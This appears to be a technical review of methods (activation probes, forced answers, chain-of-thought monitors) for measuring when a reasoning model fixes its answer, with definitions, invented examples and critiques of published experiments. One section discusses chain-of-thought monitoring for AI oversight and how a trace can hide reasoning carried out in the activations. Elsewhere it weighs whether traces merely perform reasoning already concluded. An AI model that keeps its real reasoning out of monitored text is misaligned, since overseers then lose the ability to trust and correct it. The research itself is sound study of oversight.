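# Measuring when a language model has decided on its answer: probes, forced answers and chain-of-thought monitors compared

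## Reasoning traces and the question of when the answer is fixed

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. It tends to read like a person thinking through a problem, listing possibilities, trying one, doubting it, going back and finally reaching a conclusion. But the model may have fixed its answer well before the trace states one, and in that case the later part of the trace may have contributed little to the answer. Researchers have three main ways to find out when the model fixed its answer. They can read the numbers inside the model, interrupt it and demand an answer, or have a second model read the trace.

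### How a model writes a trace and then an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These are the next-token probabilities. The software running the model draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Before the softmax, the software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature. Values below 1 make the most likely tokens even more likely, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Because of the random draw, asking the same question twice can produce two different traces, and sometimes two different answers.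 The "final answer" in this field therefore means the answer at the end of one trace, whether or not it is correct.

A model becomes a reasoning model mostly through its training. A standard example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and look inside. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model attempted problems, and training strengthened whatever earned a reward. Under fixed rules, the model was rewarded for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers. Neither rule checked whether the reasoning accurately described how the model got its answer. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added training on curated examples of long reasoning.

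*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes the fixed layout of such a model's output: the prompt, an opening marker, the thoughts, an end-of-thinking marker, and a short conclusion containing the answer. Normally the model produces the end-of-thinking marker when it has finished thinking. An experimenter can also insert the marker anywhere in the trace, and the model will then write the conclusion as if it had produced the marker itself.

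To study points within a trace, researchers first divide it into steps. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits the trace at blank lines, so each paragraph is a step. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses single sentences and writes the trace as a sequence $R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n$. A prefix is the trace from its start to a chosen point, such as $R_1$ to $R_i$, and the empty prefix, with no reasoning, also counts. The choice of step limits how precisely researchers can locate a change. Measuring only at paragraph ends, for example, can't show whether a change came at the first sentence of a paragraph or the last. Because traces vary a good deal in length, *Reasoning Theater* usually gives positions as a percentage of the whole trace, which allows averaging over many traces.

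### An example

In one of the DeepSeek-R1 traces that Boppana and colleagues publish, the model answers a history question about what the term "New World Order" meant. Of the four options, D is "None of the above". The model starts by writing that it needs to recall the term, then reasons through all four options three separate times before answering B.

Even a careful reading of the text can't establish when the model settled on B. It may have done so before writing a word, in which case all three rounds came after the decision. The first round may have settled the answer, and the other two may have been checks. Or the model may still have been able to choose a different answer until late in the third round.

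Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, put the same question about models that choose whether to call an outside software tool: does the model think first and then decide, or decide first and then think? (The word "decide" can mean several different things here, and the answer depends on which of them one has in mind.)

### What there is to read inside the model

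For each token, the model starts with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the list using the numbers already in it and information from earlier tokens. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, according to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026). *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports 36 layers and 2,880 numbers per token for GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger open-weight OpenAI model and the other main subject of Boppana and colleagues' experiments.

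These vectors are the model's activations. GPT-OSS 120B produces 36 × 2,880 = 103,680 of these numbers per token, or more than a hundred million for a trace of a thousand tokens. The model computes its next token from the last layer's vector at the latest position, so the activations can hold a lot of information that influences the text later or never appears in it.

The layers also explain why a model would need to write a trace. Within one token, the calculation runs only from the early layers to the late ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only through a written token. A long enough chain of successive calculations therefore has to pass through the text, but a question the model can answer from memory may need only a short chain that doesn't have to. So whether the trace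 produced the answer depends on the question and the model, and can't be determined from the model's design alone.

To read an answer from the activations, researchers train a classifier, a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. They adjust its weights on examples whose labels they know until the right label tends to get the highest probability, then test it on examples left out of training. Here the label is the letter that the model eventually gave, even if that answer was wrong.

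Its accuracy is meaningful only when compared with chance level, the best score possible without knowing anything about the particular case. With four options, chance is 25% if the four letters come up equally often. If a model answers B more often than the other letters, always guessing B will beat 25%. That may be why Boppana and colleagues put chance at 28% in one of their charts for DeepSeek-R1.

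### The questions

Most of the experiments draw on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one much harder than the other.

The easier set comes from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a popular test that covers 57 subjects, including history, law, computer science and mathematics. Many of its questions have errors. Some lost part of their text when someone copied them from the original source, some have two correct options or none, and some have the wrong answer in the key. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts label the errors in 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in total. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty; in virology, the share was 57%. Boppana and colleagues used the labels in this collection, called MMLU-Redux, to cut it down to 5,280 questions.

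Boppana and colleagues describe MMLU questions as mainly a matter of recall. Models may be recalling some answers from the test itself. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often, which they take as possible evidence that the models had seen the questions in training. Such recall complicates measuring test performance, but it makes MMLU-Redux a good place to look for answers that precede the reasoning.

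GPQA-Diamond is the harder set. Its parent, GPQA, consists of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that people with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% of them right, while skilled outsiders got 34%, after spending more than half an hour on average with full web access. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. These usually take several steps of reasoning. With only 198 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

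Four-option questions suit this work because a classifier needs only four outputs, and researchers don't have to reconstruct the content of an answer from the activations. The next-token probabilities are also easy to use. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model about to answer gives B a probability of 0.30, A 0.06, C 0.03 and D 0.01, with the remaining 0.60 spread over tokens that are not option letters. Rescaling the four letter probabilities to add up to 1 gives B 75%, A 15%, C 7.5% and D 2.5%, which can be compared directly with a classifier's output. The rescaled figures leave out the other 0.60, so they can make the model's next token look more certain than it is.

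Open-ended answers are harder to compare than letters, because two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. Datta and colleagues faced this problem when they also studied models writing search queries. They converted each query into a vector and counted two queries as equal if the cosine similarity of their vectors, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, was at least 0.9. That's a reasonable rule, but a different threshold could shift the step at which the answer appears to stop changing.

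### Three methods

A probe is a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations. Researchers train it on traces with known final answers, then apply it to prefixes of new traces, where it gives a probability for each answer letter. Boppana and colleagues use an attention probe, which classifies a learned weighted average of the activations of many tokens.

To get a forced answer, the experimenter cuts the reasoning trace off partway through, adds the end-of-thinking marker and the opening of an answer, and records which letter the same model produces next.

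A chain-of-thought monitor is a second language model that is given only the question, the options and the text of the prefix. It names the answer the text points to, or replies that the text doesn't point to one yet. Boppana and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and instructed it not to work out the answer itself.

Running each method at every step of the trace produces a series of predictions, which gives a decision time, the point at which the answer is fixed according to that method. The three decision times can differ because the methods use different material. A probe needs the model's activations, so in practice the researcher must have the model's weights. Forcing an answer requires control over how the model's output continues. A monitor can work on any readable trace. A method can also pick up an answer that the model hasn't settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When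 Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, observe that a model weighing several candidates in its trace has to name them there, and that an answer can be readable in the activations before the model has decided on it.

### Who needs to know

One group reads traces to monitor AI systems. Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from AI companies, government institutes and elsewhere, recommend the practice as an additional layer of safety. Their proposed monitor has a broader task than naming an answer letter. It reads the trace along with other information and flags anything suspicious, so that operators can block a response, substitute a safer action or investigate. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as deception or reliance on a particular hint. Korbak and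 colleagues argue that the model has to reason in writing on hard tasks because of the way its layers work. On easier tasks it may only tend to do so, and they consider that tendency less robust to depend on. They also warn that a trace can look harmless when the harmful reasoning took place in the activations.

When the model decides affects what these readers can infer from a passage. If the model fixed its answer at step 3, an argument it wrote at step 20 did not produce that answer. The argument might still match the model's real grounds, but an auditor would want some other reason to believe so. A monitor that takes an even-handed survey of the options at face value may report that the model is uncertain when it isn't.

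The other group wants to save computation. Reasoning models often continue after the solution has stabilised, which *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) says wastes tokens and keeps users waiting. Datta and colleagues also point to the energy used. Early-exit methods apply a rule to the question and the trace so far to decide when to end the reasoning. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes a crude version that adds the end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final Answer:" after a set number of tokens. A better rule would end the reasoning once the answer had stopped changing, which requires estimating the decision time while the model is still writing. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* argues that rules based on the current answer alone risk stopping too soon, because a confident or stable answer can appear before the model has finished exploring and correcting itself.

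The two groups can tolerate different mistakes. Early exit is judged by whether the answer is right and how many tokens it took, so a probe that predicts the correct letter at step 5 has done well even if the model would not have settled on an answer until step 15. An auditor relying on the same probe would wrongly conclude that the reasoning in those ten steps didn't affect the answer.

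## What it can mean to say that a model has decided

Researchers who write that a model has "decided", has "committed" or "knows its answer" may mean any of at least five different properties, and an answer can have one of them at a given prefix while lacking most of the others. A probe that predicts the final answer early in a trace may therefore have detected something other than a decision.

### Five senses

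| Sense | What it means for answer C at a given prefix | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A classifier can predict C from the activations | Probe |
| Elicitable | The model gives C if someone stops it there and demands an answer | Forced answer |
| Stated | The text so far gives C as its answer | Chain-of-thought monitor |
| Settled | Nearly all continuations end in C, from this prefix and from every later one | Sampled continuations |
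| Causally fixed | Changing the rest of the reasoning does not change C | Edits to the reasoning |

Whether an answer is decodable depends on the classifier as well as on the activations, since a larger classifier may find an answer that a smaller one misses.

A model that must choose a letter will nearly always give one when stopped, so some answer is elicitable at almost every prefix. Researchers then have to choose which forced answer counts as the decision. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first step at which the forced answer is correct, even if it changes afterwards. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, uses the first step from which it stays correct:

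$$k^* = \min\{k : A_j = 1 \text{ for every } j \ge k\}$$

Here $A_j$ is 1 if the forced answer at step $j$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. Dalton had versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open-weight model, add four-digit and six-digit numbers. Their forced answers were often correct before any reasoning, became wrong once the reasoning began, and were correct again near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of traces in any condition had reached $k^*$. When a trace goes from right to wrong and back, the rule in *Drop the Act* puts the decision at the start and Dalton's puts it near the end. Both rules depend on the correct answer, so neither can be used to find when a model firmly settled on a wrong one.

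Models sometimes give an answer without first stating it in their written reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) covers 1,276 decisions in which a model reasoned in writing and then moved left, right, up or down. The analysis found a commitment in the text for 753 of them, so the other 523 have no stated decision time.

For "settled", let $s_t(a)$ be the share of continuations from step $t$ that end in answer $a$. The answer $a$ is settled at step $t$ if, for some small error $\varepsilon$ such as 0.05,

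$$s_u(a) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every step } u \ge t$$

Researchers estimate this share by having the model finish the same prefix many times, which takes a lot of compute. The model also has to sample its tokens randomly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that a model that always picks its most likely token will reproduce the rest of the same trace every time, so agreement among its continuations is uninformative.

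Zhang and colleagues measure commitment without sampling. At each token they compare the probabilities of a "yes" and a "no" verdict, and they date the commitment to the first point where the eventual verdict leads by a set margin and never falls behind afterwards. On simple tasks, such as saying whether a sum is even, this point came on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. I think this measure is closer to "elicitable" than to "settled", because it scores the verdict as if the model were about to give it, without letting the model reason further.

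An answer is "causally fixed" only against a particular kind of change. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five ordinary instruction-following models yes-or-no tasks, including one on spotting anachronisms. Just before the reasoning began, their probes predicted the final answer on that task with an AUC of at least 0.988. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing.) Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers, but replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half of them in every model. The answers were therefore mostly fixed against removing the reasoning, but not against substituting a bad argument.

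Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made smaller changes. They located the commitment boundary, the step at which confidence in the forced answer jumps most, in traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote for hard competition mathematics problems. Then they shifted some of the numbers in the text by up to 5 and forced an answer. When they altered 20% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes were in the text up to the boundary and in 95% if they were in the text after it. With half altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text mattered less, though altering half of its numbers still changed 28% of answers. Some of those answers may have changed because the model copied an altered answer from the text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model reading a finished chain tends to give the answer written there, even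 when the steps imply a different one. Altering a written answer could therefore change the output without showing that the reasoning around it had any effect.

If the changes include everything the model might have written itself, a causally fixed answer is also settled. But an answer can be settled without being causally fixed. For example, suppose a model multiplies large numbers reliably, but only when it writes out the working. Nearly all its continuations from the empty prefix end in the right product, so the answer is settled before the model has done any of the multiplication. If it is forced to answer at that point, though, it will probably give a wrong number, and changing a digit in the working may well change its final answer.

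### Hard cases

A probe's success in predicting a model's answer doesn't show that the model has already drawn a conclusion, because the probe may be using features of the question that correlate with the answer. If a question asks for the capital of France, for example, anyone who knows the answer can predict the model's choice without seeing its activations. Comparing the probe with a text-only baseline, a predictor that sees only the question or the written text, shows how much the probe adds. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning predicted a model's decision with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68. The text-only baseline reached 0.631, a difference that could easily be chance. At the end of the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. The experiment had only 196 cases and four positions, so it locates the change only roughly, somewhere in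 the last quarter of the reasoning.

A student who has to hand in an exam halfway through a question will circle something. The circled letter is elicitable, but it may be a guess that another minute of work would have changed. Models also guess when made to answer early. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) demanded an answer every 64 tokens in 1,500 traces on mathematics problems. In 736 of the traces, the model gave the same answer to several demands in a row and later abandoned it, and 84.2% of those traces ended in a correct answer. Repeating the demand therefore doesn't separate a guess from a settled answer, since the model may make the same guess each time.

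A model can also switch answers after seeming sure. Boppana and colleagues publish a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 works out what a line of code prints in Python 3. Their probe's confidence in B, the answer under Python 2's rules, reached 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38 the model noticed the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed too. If the text had concluded B at step 30, a monitor reporting B at that point would have been right about the text, even though B was not the final answer. To date the final decision, a researcher must also require that the model doesn't retract the statement later, which can only be checked in the rest of the trace. Dating $k^*$ or settling also requires the rest of the trace, at least for anyone watching a single trace as the model writes it.

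An answer can also turn on one random choice of word. Imagine that a model is about to write either "so", with probability 0.7, or "however", with probability 0.3. After "so" it always ends in C, and after "however" it always ends in A. Before the draw, the share of continuations ending in C is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

Suppose the next word a model draws will settle its answer, and there is a 70% chance that it settles on "yes". The share of continuations that end in "yes" is then 0.7 before the draw and either 1 or 0 after it. In general, the share at one step is the average of the shares at all the possible next steps, weighted by their probabilities. A probe that reads the text before this draw can't be right more than 70% of the time over repeated runs, because the activations are the same in every run. The answer isn't settled until the model writes the word, however late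 that is.

### The common argument

These distinctions matter for an argument that often accompanies early probe results:

1. The final answer is decodable early in the trace.
2. The decodable information is what produces the final answer.
3. The text does not yet state the answer.
4. So the model has decided, and the text conceals this.

Boppana and colleagues come close to making the whole argument when they write that a confident model "continues generating tokens without revealing its internal belief". Later in the paper, they more cautiously call the pattern "consistent with a conclusion being reached early". Datta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from forced answers alone, so the first premise of their version would have to be that the answer can be elicited early.

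A probe is evidence of early decodability only if it predicts the final answer on held-out traces better than chance and better than a text-only baseline. It must also be predicting the final answer rather than the option the model is about to mention. A probe that passes these tests with very high accuracy is also evidence that most continuations already led to the same answer. At any prefix, a probe's expected accuracy can't exceed the share of continuations that end in the most common answer, so 95% accuracy at step 1 shows that this share averaged at least 95% over those traces. High confidence on a single trace doesn't show this.

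To establish that decoded information produces the answer, researchers have to change the information and see whether the answer changes. Prediction alone isn't enough, because activations may contain a good indicator of the answer that the model never uses, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that hidden states should be the default object of study, but counts a probe result without a successful intervention only as predictive evidence about timing.

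Cox and colleagues added the direction their probe had found to the activations while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than adding a random direction of the same size, which is decent evidence that the direction affects the answer. But they added it at every token, including those where the model wrote its answer, so they may have changed the answer directly at the end without changing an early decision. They also had little success changing answers this way in the one reasoning model they tried. When Han and colleagues swapped activations in an exploratory test, they could change which option the model mentioned next, but its eventual answer hardly changed. Information can therefore be decodable and strongly affect the text without controlling the answer.

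We need a reliable way to read the text before we can claim that it has not stated the answer. A monitor instructed to look for an explicit "the answer is C" will report a later time than one instructed to count a strong hint, so a gap between probe and monitor may partly reflect the monitor's instructions. Comparing the monitor's reports with those of human readers would help check its accuracy.

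Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they establish only that unstated information, present early, influences the answer. Further reasoning might still overturn that answer. To say that the model has decided, one needs sampled continuations showing that the answer is settled, or edits showing that it is causally fixed. A text can also leave out an answer without concealing it. The model may be checking an answer it already favours, and a check that could have changed the answer is a real part of the reasoning. To claim concealment, one needs a passage that presents the question as open when the answer is already settled, and preferably evidence that the passage could not have changed the answer. *Drop the Act* similarly distinguishes whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable from whether the written steps caused the answer.

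### An invented ten-step trace

In this invented example, a model answers a four-option question in ten steps, and its final answer is C. Researchers study the model with a probe, two differently worded demands for an answer, sampled continuations and a monitor.

| Step | Probe's probability for C | Forced answer, wording 1 | Forced answer, wording 2 | Continuations ending in C | Answer stated in the text |
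|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | B | B | 50% | none |
| 2 | 0.9 | B | B | 55% | none |
| 3 | 0.9 | C | B | 60% | none |
| 4 | 0.9 | C | B | 70% | none |
| 5 | 0.9 | C | C | 85% | none |
| 6–8 | 0.9 | C | C | 97% | none |
| 9–10 | 0.9 | C | C | 97% | C |

With a threshold of 0.9, the probe's decision time is step 1. The forced answer stops changing at step 3 under one wording and at step 5 under the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the answer is settled once the share reaches 95% and stays there, which happens at step 6. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, it settles at step 5, and with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, it never settles within the ten steps. The monitor's decision time is step 9.

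The probe may look wrong at step 3, where it gives C a probability of 0.9 and only 60% of continuations end in C. But a probe's probabilities can be accurate across many traces without matching the share in each one. Say it gives its favoured letter 0.9 in 1,000 traces. In 800 of them, 97.5% of continuations end in that letter, and in the other 200, including this one, 60% do. The expected number of traces ending in the favoured letter is

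$$800 \times 0.975 + 200 \times 0.6 = 780 + 120 = 900$$

That is exactly 90%. The two forced answers at step 3 can also both be correct records, since each is what the model writes in reply to a particular demand. The monitor correctly reports nothing before step 9, because no answer has appeared in the text by then. All five decision times are accurate, and they differ because they are the times of different events.

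The choice between the two wordings changes what one would say about the reasoning. Steps 1 to 8 look performative if judged by the gap between probe and monitor, but only steps 6 to 8 might be if judged by the sampled continuations. At step 3, 60% of continuations ended in the answer this run reached, and 40% still ended in another. The 60% is an average over everything the model might have written next, so its rise to 97% in this trace means that other versions of steps 4 to 6 would have lowered it. An auditor who dismissed those steps as performative would miss the text that separated this run from the ones that ended in another answer. Someone who only wanted the model's answer with less computation could have used the first wording, stopped at step 3 and got the same letter.

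The table doesn't show when C became causally fixed, because nobody edited the reasoning. Suppose that after step 7 a researcher inserts a false sentence ruling out C, and the model answers A instead of C. C was settled at step 7, since the model would almost never have written such a sentence itself, but it was not causally fixed against that edit.

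## Probes trained on a model's activations

To build an answer probe, researchers run the model on a few thousand questions and save its activations and traces. They label every prefix of a trace with the letter the model gave at the end, whether or not it was correct. All prefixes of one trace therefore share a label, even those in which the text favoured a different answer. In the Python trace, for example, the prefix ending at step 30 is labelled C, although the model still favoured B at that point.

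Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce its loss, the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the probe gave to the label. Suppose that a group of prefixes look alike to the probe, and that a share $\pi$ of them end in B. If the probe gives B the probability $p$ on all of them, its average loss (counting the other three letters together) is

$$-\pi\log p-(1-\pi)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p=\pi$. Training therefore pushes the probe's output towards the share of similar prefixes that ended in B. That can differ from how strongly the model favours B at the time. If a model often leans towards A early on and then drops it, a good probe will learn to discount the early lean.

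Boppana and colleagues trained one probe for each layer of DeepSeek-R1. They cut the training traces at random points so that the probes would work on prefixes of any length, then tested the probes at every position in the traces of 528 held-out MMLU-Redux questions. Holding out whole questions matters because prefixes of the same trace have so much in common. If some were in the training set and others in the test set, a probe could score well by memorising each question's label.

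The main score is the probe's accuracy averaged over all positions in a trace and then over questions. This average includes positions near the end, where the text often states the answer, so a high score doesn't show how early the answer becomes readable. Measuring that requires the accuracy at each position.

### One token or the whole prefix

The simplest probe reads one token. Let $h_t$ be the activation vector of token $t$ in one layer. A linear probe gives letter $k$ the probability

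$$p_k=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h_t+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h_t+b_j}}$$

where $w_k$ is a list of learned weights for that letter, as long as $h_t$, and $b_k$ is a learned constant. The dot product $w_k\cdot h_t$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives a common reason for staying with such a simple function. A more powerful classifier may do some of the computation itself, and researchers would then wrongly credit the model with the result.

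Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, introduced the attention probe that Boppana and colleagues use. They were testing whether sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into more interpretable parts, make better probes, and they wanted a strong ordinary probe for comparison. Their version answers yes-or-no questions with two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$. For four letters, each letter $k$ needs its own vector $v_k$:

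$$\alpha_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}e^{q\cdot h_s}},\qquad z_k=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\,(v_k\cdot h_t)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the prefix. The product $q\cdot h_t$ scores how relevant token $t$ is, and $\alpha_t$ is the weight computed from that score, with the weights adding up to 1. The product $v_k\cdot h_t$ is the evidence for letter $k$ at token $t$, and $z_k$ is the weighted average of this evidence. A softmax over the four values of $z_k$ gives the probabilities.

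Suppose one token in a 1,000-token prefix has a relevance score of 8 and the others have 0. Its weight is $e^8/(e^8+999)$, or about 0.75, so it largely determines the output. A plain average would give it a weight of 0.001. With the same scores in a 10,000-token prefix, its weight falls from 0.75 to 0.23, so early evidence can have less effect as the trace grows unless later tokens repeat it.

On DeepSeek-R1, the attention probe scored 87.98% and the linear probe 31.85%. Boppana and colleagues put random guessing at 25%. The attention probe is not much bigger than the linear probe. For GPT-OSS 120B, which has 2,880 numbers per token, a linear probe for four letters has 11,520 weights and an attention probe has 14,400, excluding constants. The difference in scores probably comes from how much of the prefix each probe can use.

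A model doesn't need to store its answer in every token. When it writes the final letter, its layers can draw on any earlier token, so an answer worked out at the end of one sentence can stay there. The activations of a comma 200 tokens later may hold little beyond what the model needs to produce the next word. A linear probe applies the same weights to both tokens, and at most positions it will detect no answer. Boppana and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that the model's "belief state" changes at specific tokens.

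Single tokens do seem to contain some information. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* found that a linear probe could use one token to estimate roughly how far the model had got through its trace, though less well on longer traces. A single-token probe can also predict answers if it always reads the same informative position, such as the last token before the reasoning starts.

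The 31.85% may also slightly understate how well a linear probe can perform. Boppana and colleagues trained it with the settings that had worked best for the attention probe, and such settings can matter a great deal. When they lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$, the attention probe dropped to about 25.5%. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that researchers should tune a baseline as carefully as the method they want to promote. A tuned linear probe might well beat 32%, although it would have to improve much more to reach 88%.

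### What random labels rule out

A probe that scores 88% might be computing some of the answers itself. To test this, Boppana and colleagues trained the same attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24% at its best layer. They conclude that their probes read information from the activations and do no separate computation.

The control doesn't support that conclusion. Random labels have no connection with the questions, so a probe would score at chance on new questions whether it read out a stored answer or solved every question from scratch. The control can, however, catch a faulty evaluation. For example, if test questions had leaked into the training set, the probe could have memorised their random labels and scored well above chance.

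Han and colleagues tested the effect of classifier size more directly. They used a synthetic reasoning task with several candidate answers and trained four classifiers of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million weights, to predict a model's answer from its activations before any reasoning. Accuracy on the training questions rose with size from 30.0% to 95.9%, but accuracy on new questions stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, close to the 17.6% expected by chance. The larger classifiers had memorised more training answers without learning to solve the task. This is some reassurance that large probes don't work out the answer themselves, although this task would be hard for any classifier to solve because the model itself needs written reasoning to do it.

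Boppana and colleagues' comparison between layers is better evidence than their use of random labels that the probes detect the model's answer instead of deriving it from the text. Early and late layers process the same text, so a probe that could derive the answer from the words alone should also work on early layers. On DeepSeek-R1, probes on early layers fail, and the answer becomes readable only from about layer 20. The argument is weaker for GPT-OSS, where probes on the first few layers also had some success.

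Information that a probe can read may not help the model. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma-2-9B on a bracket-matching task. Linear probes recovered the nesting depth with 82.0% accuracy, but the model got none of the problems right when it wrote out its full reasoning.

### Picking the best layer

Boppana and colleagues report the accuracy of whichever layer did best on the test questions. This inflates the score, because the top layer did best partly by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues warn against this practice. They choose between probes using separate validation data and use the test data only for the final score.

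Reporting the best layer inflates the main result only slightly. With 528 questions, an 88% score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If 40 equally good layers had independent errors, the best would score about 2.2 standard errors, or 3 points, too high on average. The layers' scores all come from the same traces, so their errors overlap and the inflation is probably smaller. The random-label probe gives a rough check, because its 28.24% is also the best of many layers and is still close to chance. Boppana and colleagues also chose their training settings by test accuracy, which may add a little more inflation, but these effects are far too small to explain the gap between 88% and 32%.

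Finer comparisons are less reliable. The GPQA-Diamond test set had only 157 questions, so the standard error is nearly 4 points. The analyses of DeepSeek-R1 also use different layers: layer 32 for the main MMLU score, layer 39 for the transfer score on GPQA-Diamond, and layer 52 for the charts of accuracy by position on GPQA-Diamond. Probes at two layers may cross a confidence threshold at different steps, so anyone using a probe to measure decision times should fix the layer in advance.

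Han and colleagues chose two layers in advance when they trained full-prefix attention probes on Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open-weight model. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and tested them on 467 other MMLU questions, using only positions where the model was about to mention an option other than its final answer. Even at these positions, the probe beat a constant guess of the most common letter by 62.8 points at one layer and 57.6 at the other. An attention probe can therefore predict the model's final answer well even when researchers don't pick the best layer after seeing the results.

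The layer problem is worse in the distilled models, smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The best layers scored as follows on MMLU-Redux:

| Distilled model (billions of weights) | Best layer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 55.38% |
| 7 | 64.46% |
| 14 | 71.81% |
| 32 | 73.41% |

In the 14-billion-parameter model, probes on most layers failed to find the answer at all, and results for the 32-billion-parameter model also varied erratically between layers. Boppana and colleagues suspect unstable training. That seems likely, because each layer only adjusts the vector it receives, so an answer readable in one layer should rarely vanish in the next and then return. They also used a learning rate five times higher than for R1 itself, which could have contributed. If training failed in most layers, a better-trained probe might have beaten the best score in the table, and the 1.6-point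 difference between the two largest models can't support any conclusion about model size.

Repeating a probe's training from different random starting points would show how often training fails. When Han and colleagues did this for a smaller Qwen model, one of three final-answer probes at the deeper layer, which differed only in their starting points, did not improve on the validation data. For the 7-billion distilled model, they had also tried a probe that was given only 64 tokens at a time. A quarter of the way through the trace, it predicted the final letter correctly 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues' full-prefix probe averaged 64% on the same model, though that average covers all positions. Han and colleagues rightly do not treat a failed probe as evidence that the information is absent.

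### Transfer and calibration

Boppana and colleagues applied their MMLU-trained probes to GPQA-Diamond without retraining, to check whether the probes had learned patterns specific to MMLU questions. The probe at the best layer scored 67.77% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.74% for GPT-OSS, both far above chance. The prompt and the four answer letters were unchanged, so this tests whether a probe transfers to harder questions and new subjects, but not to a different answer format.

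The drop from 88% to 68% on DeepSeek-R1 has two possible explanations. The model may settle on an answer later when questions are hard, so the early activations don't yet contain it, or the probe may be worse at detecting the answer in these activations. Accuracy averaged over positions doesn't separate the two. Accuracy near the end of the trace would help, because the answer is usually in the text by then and a probe that transfers well should seldom miss it.

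Further training on 19 GPQA-Diamond questions raised the scores by only 0.01 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.21 for GPT-OSS. But this training can hardly have changed the probes' weights, because Boppana and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, at which a new probe had learned nothing from thousands of MMLU questions. The small gains are therefore not proof that the probes transfer perfectly.

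A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, among all the prefixes where it gives its favoured letter 80%, that letter should be right about 80% of the time. The DeepSeek-R1 probe was close to calibrated on both question sets, and the GPT-OSS probe was close on MMLU but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. This suggests that poor transfer at least partly explains the GPT-OSS probe's low score on GPQA-Diamond, because if the only problem were that the model settled on its answers late, a good probe should be less confident but still calibrated.

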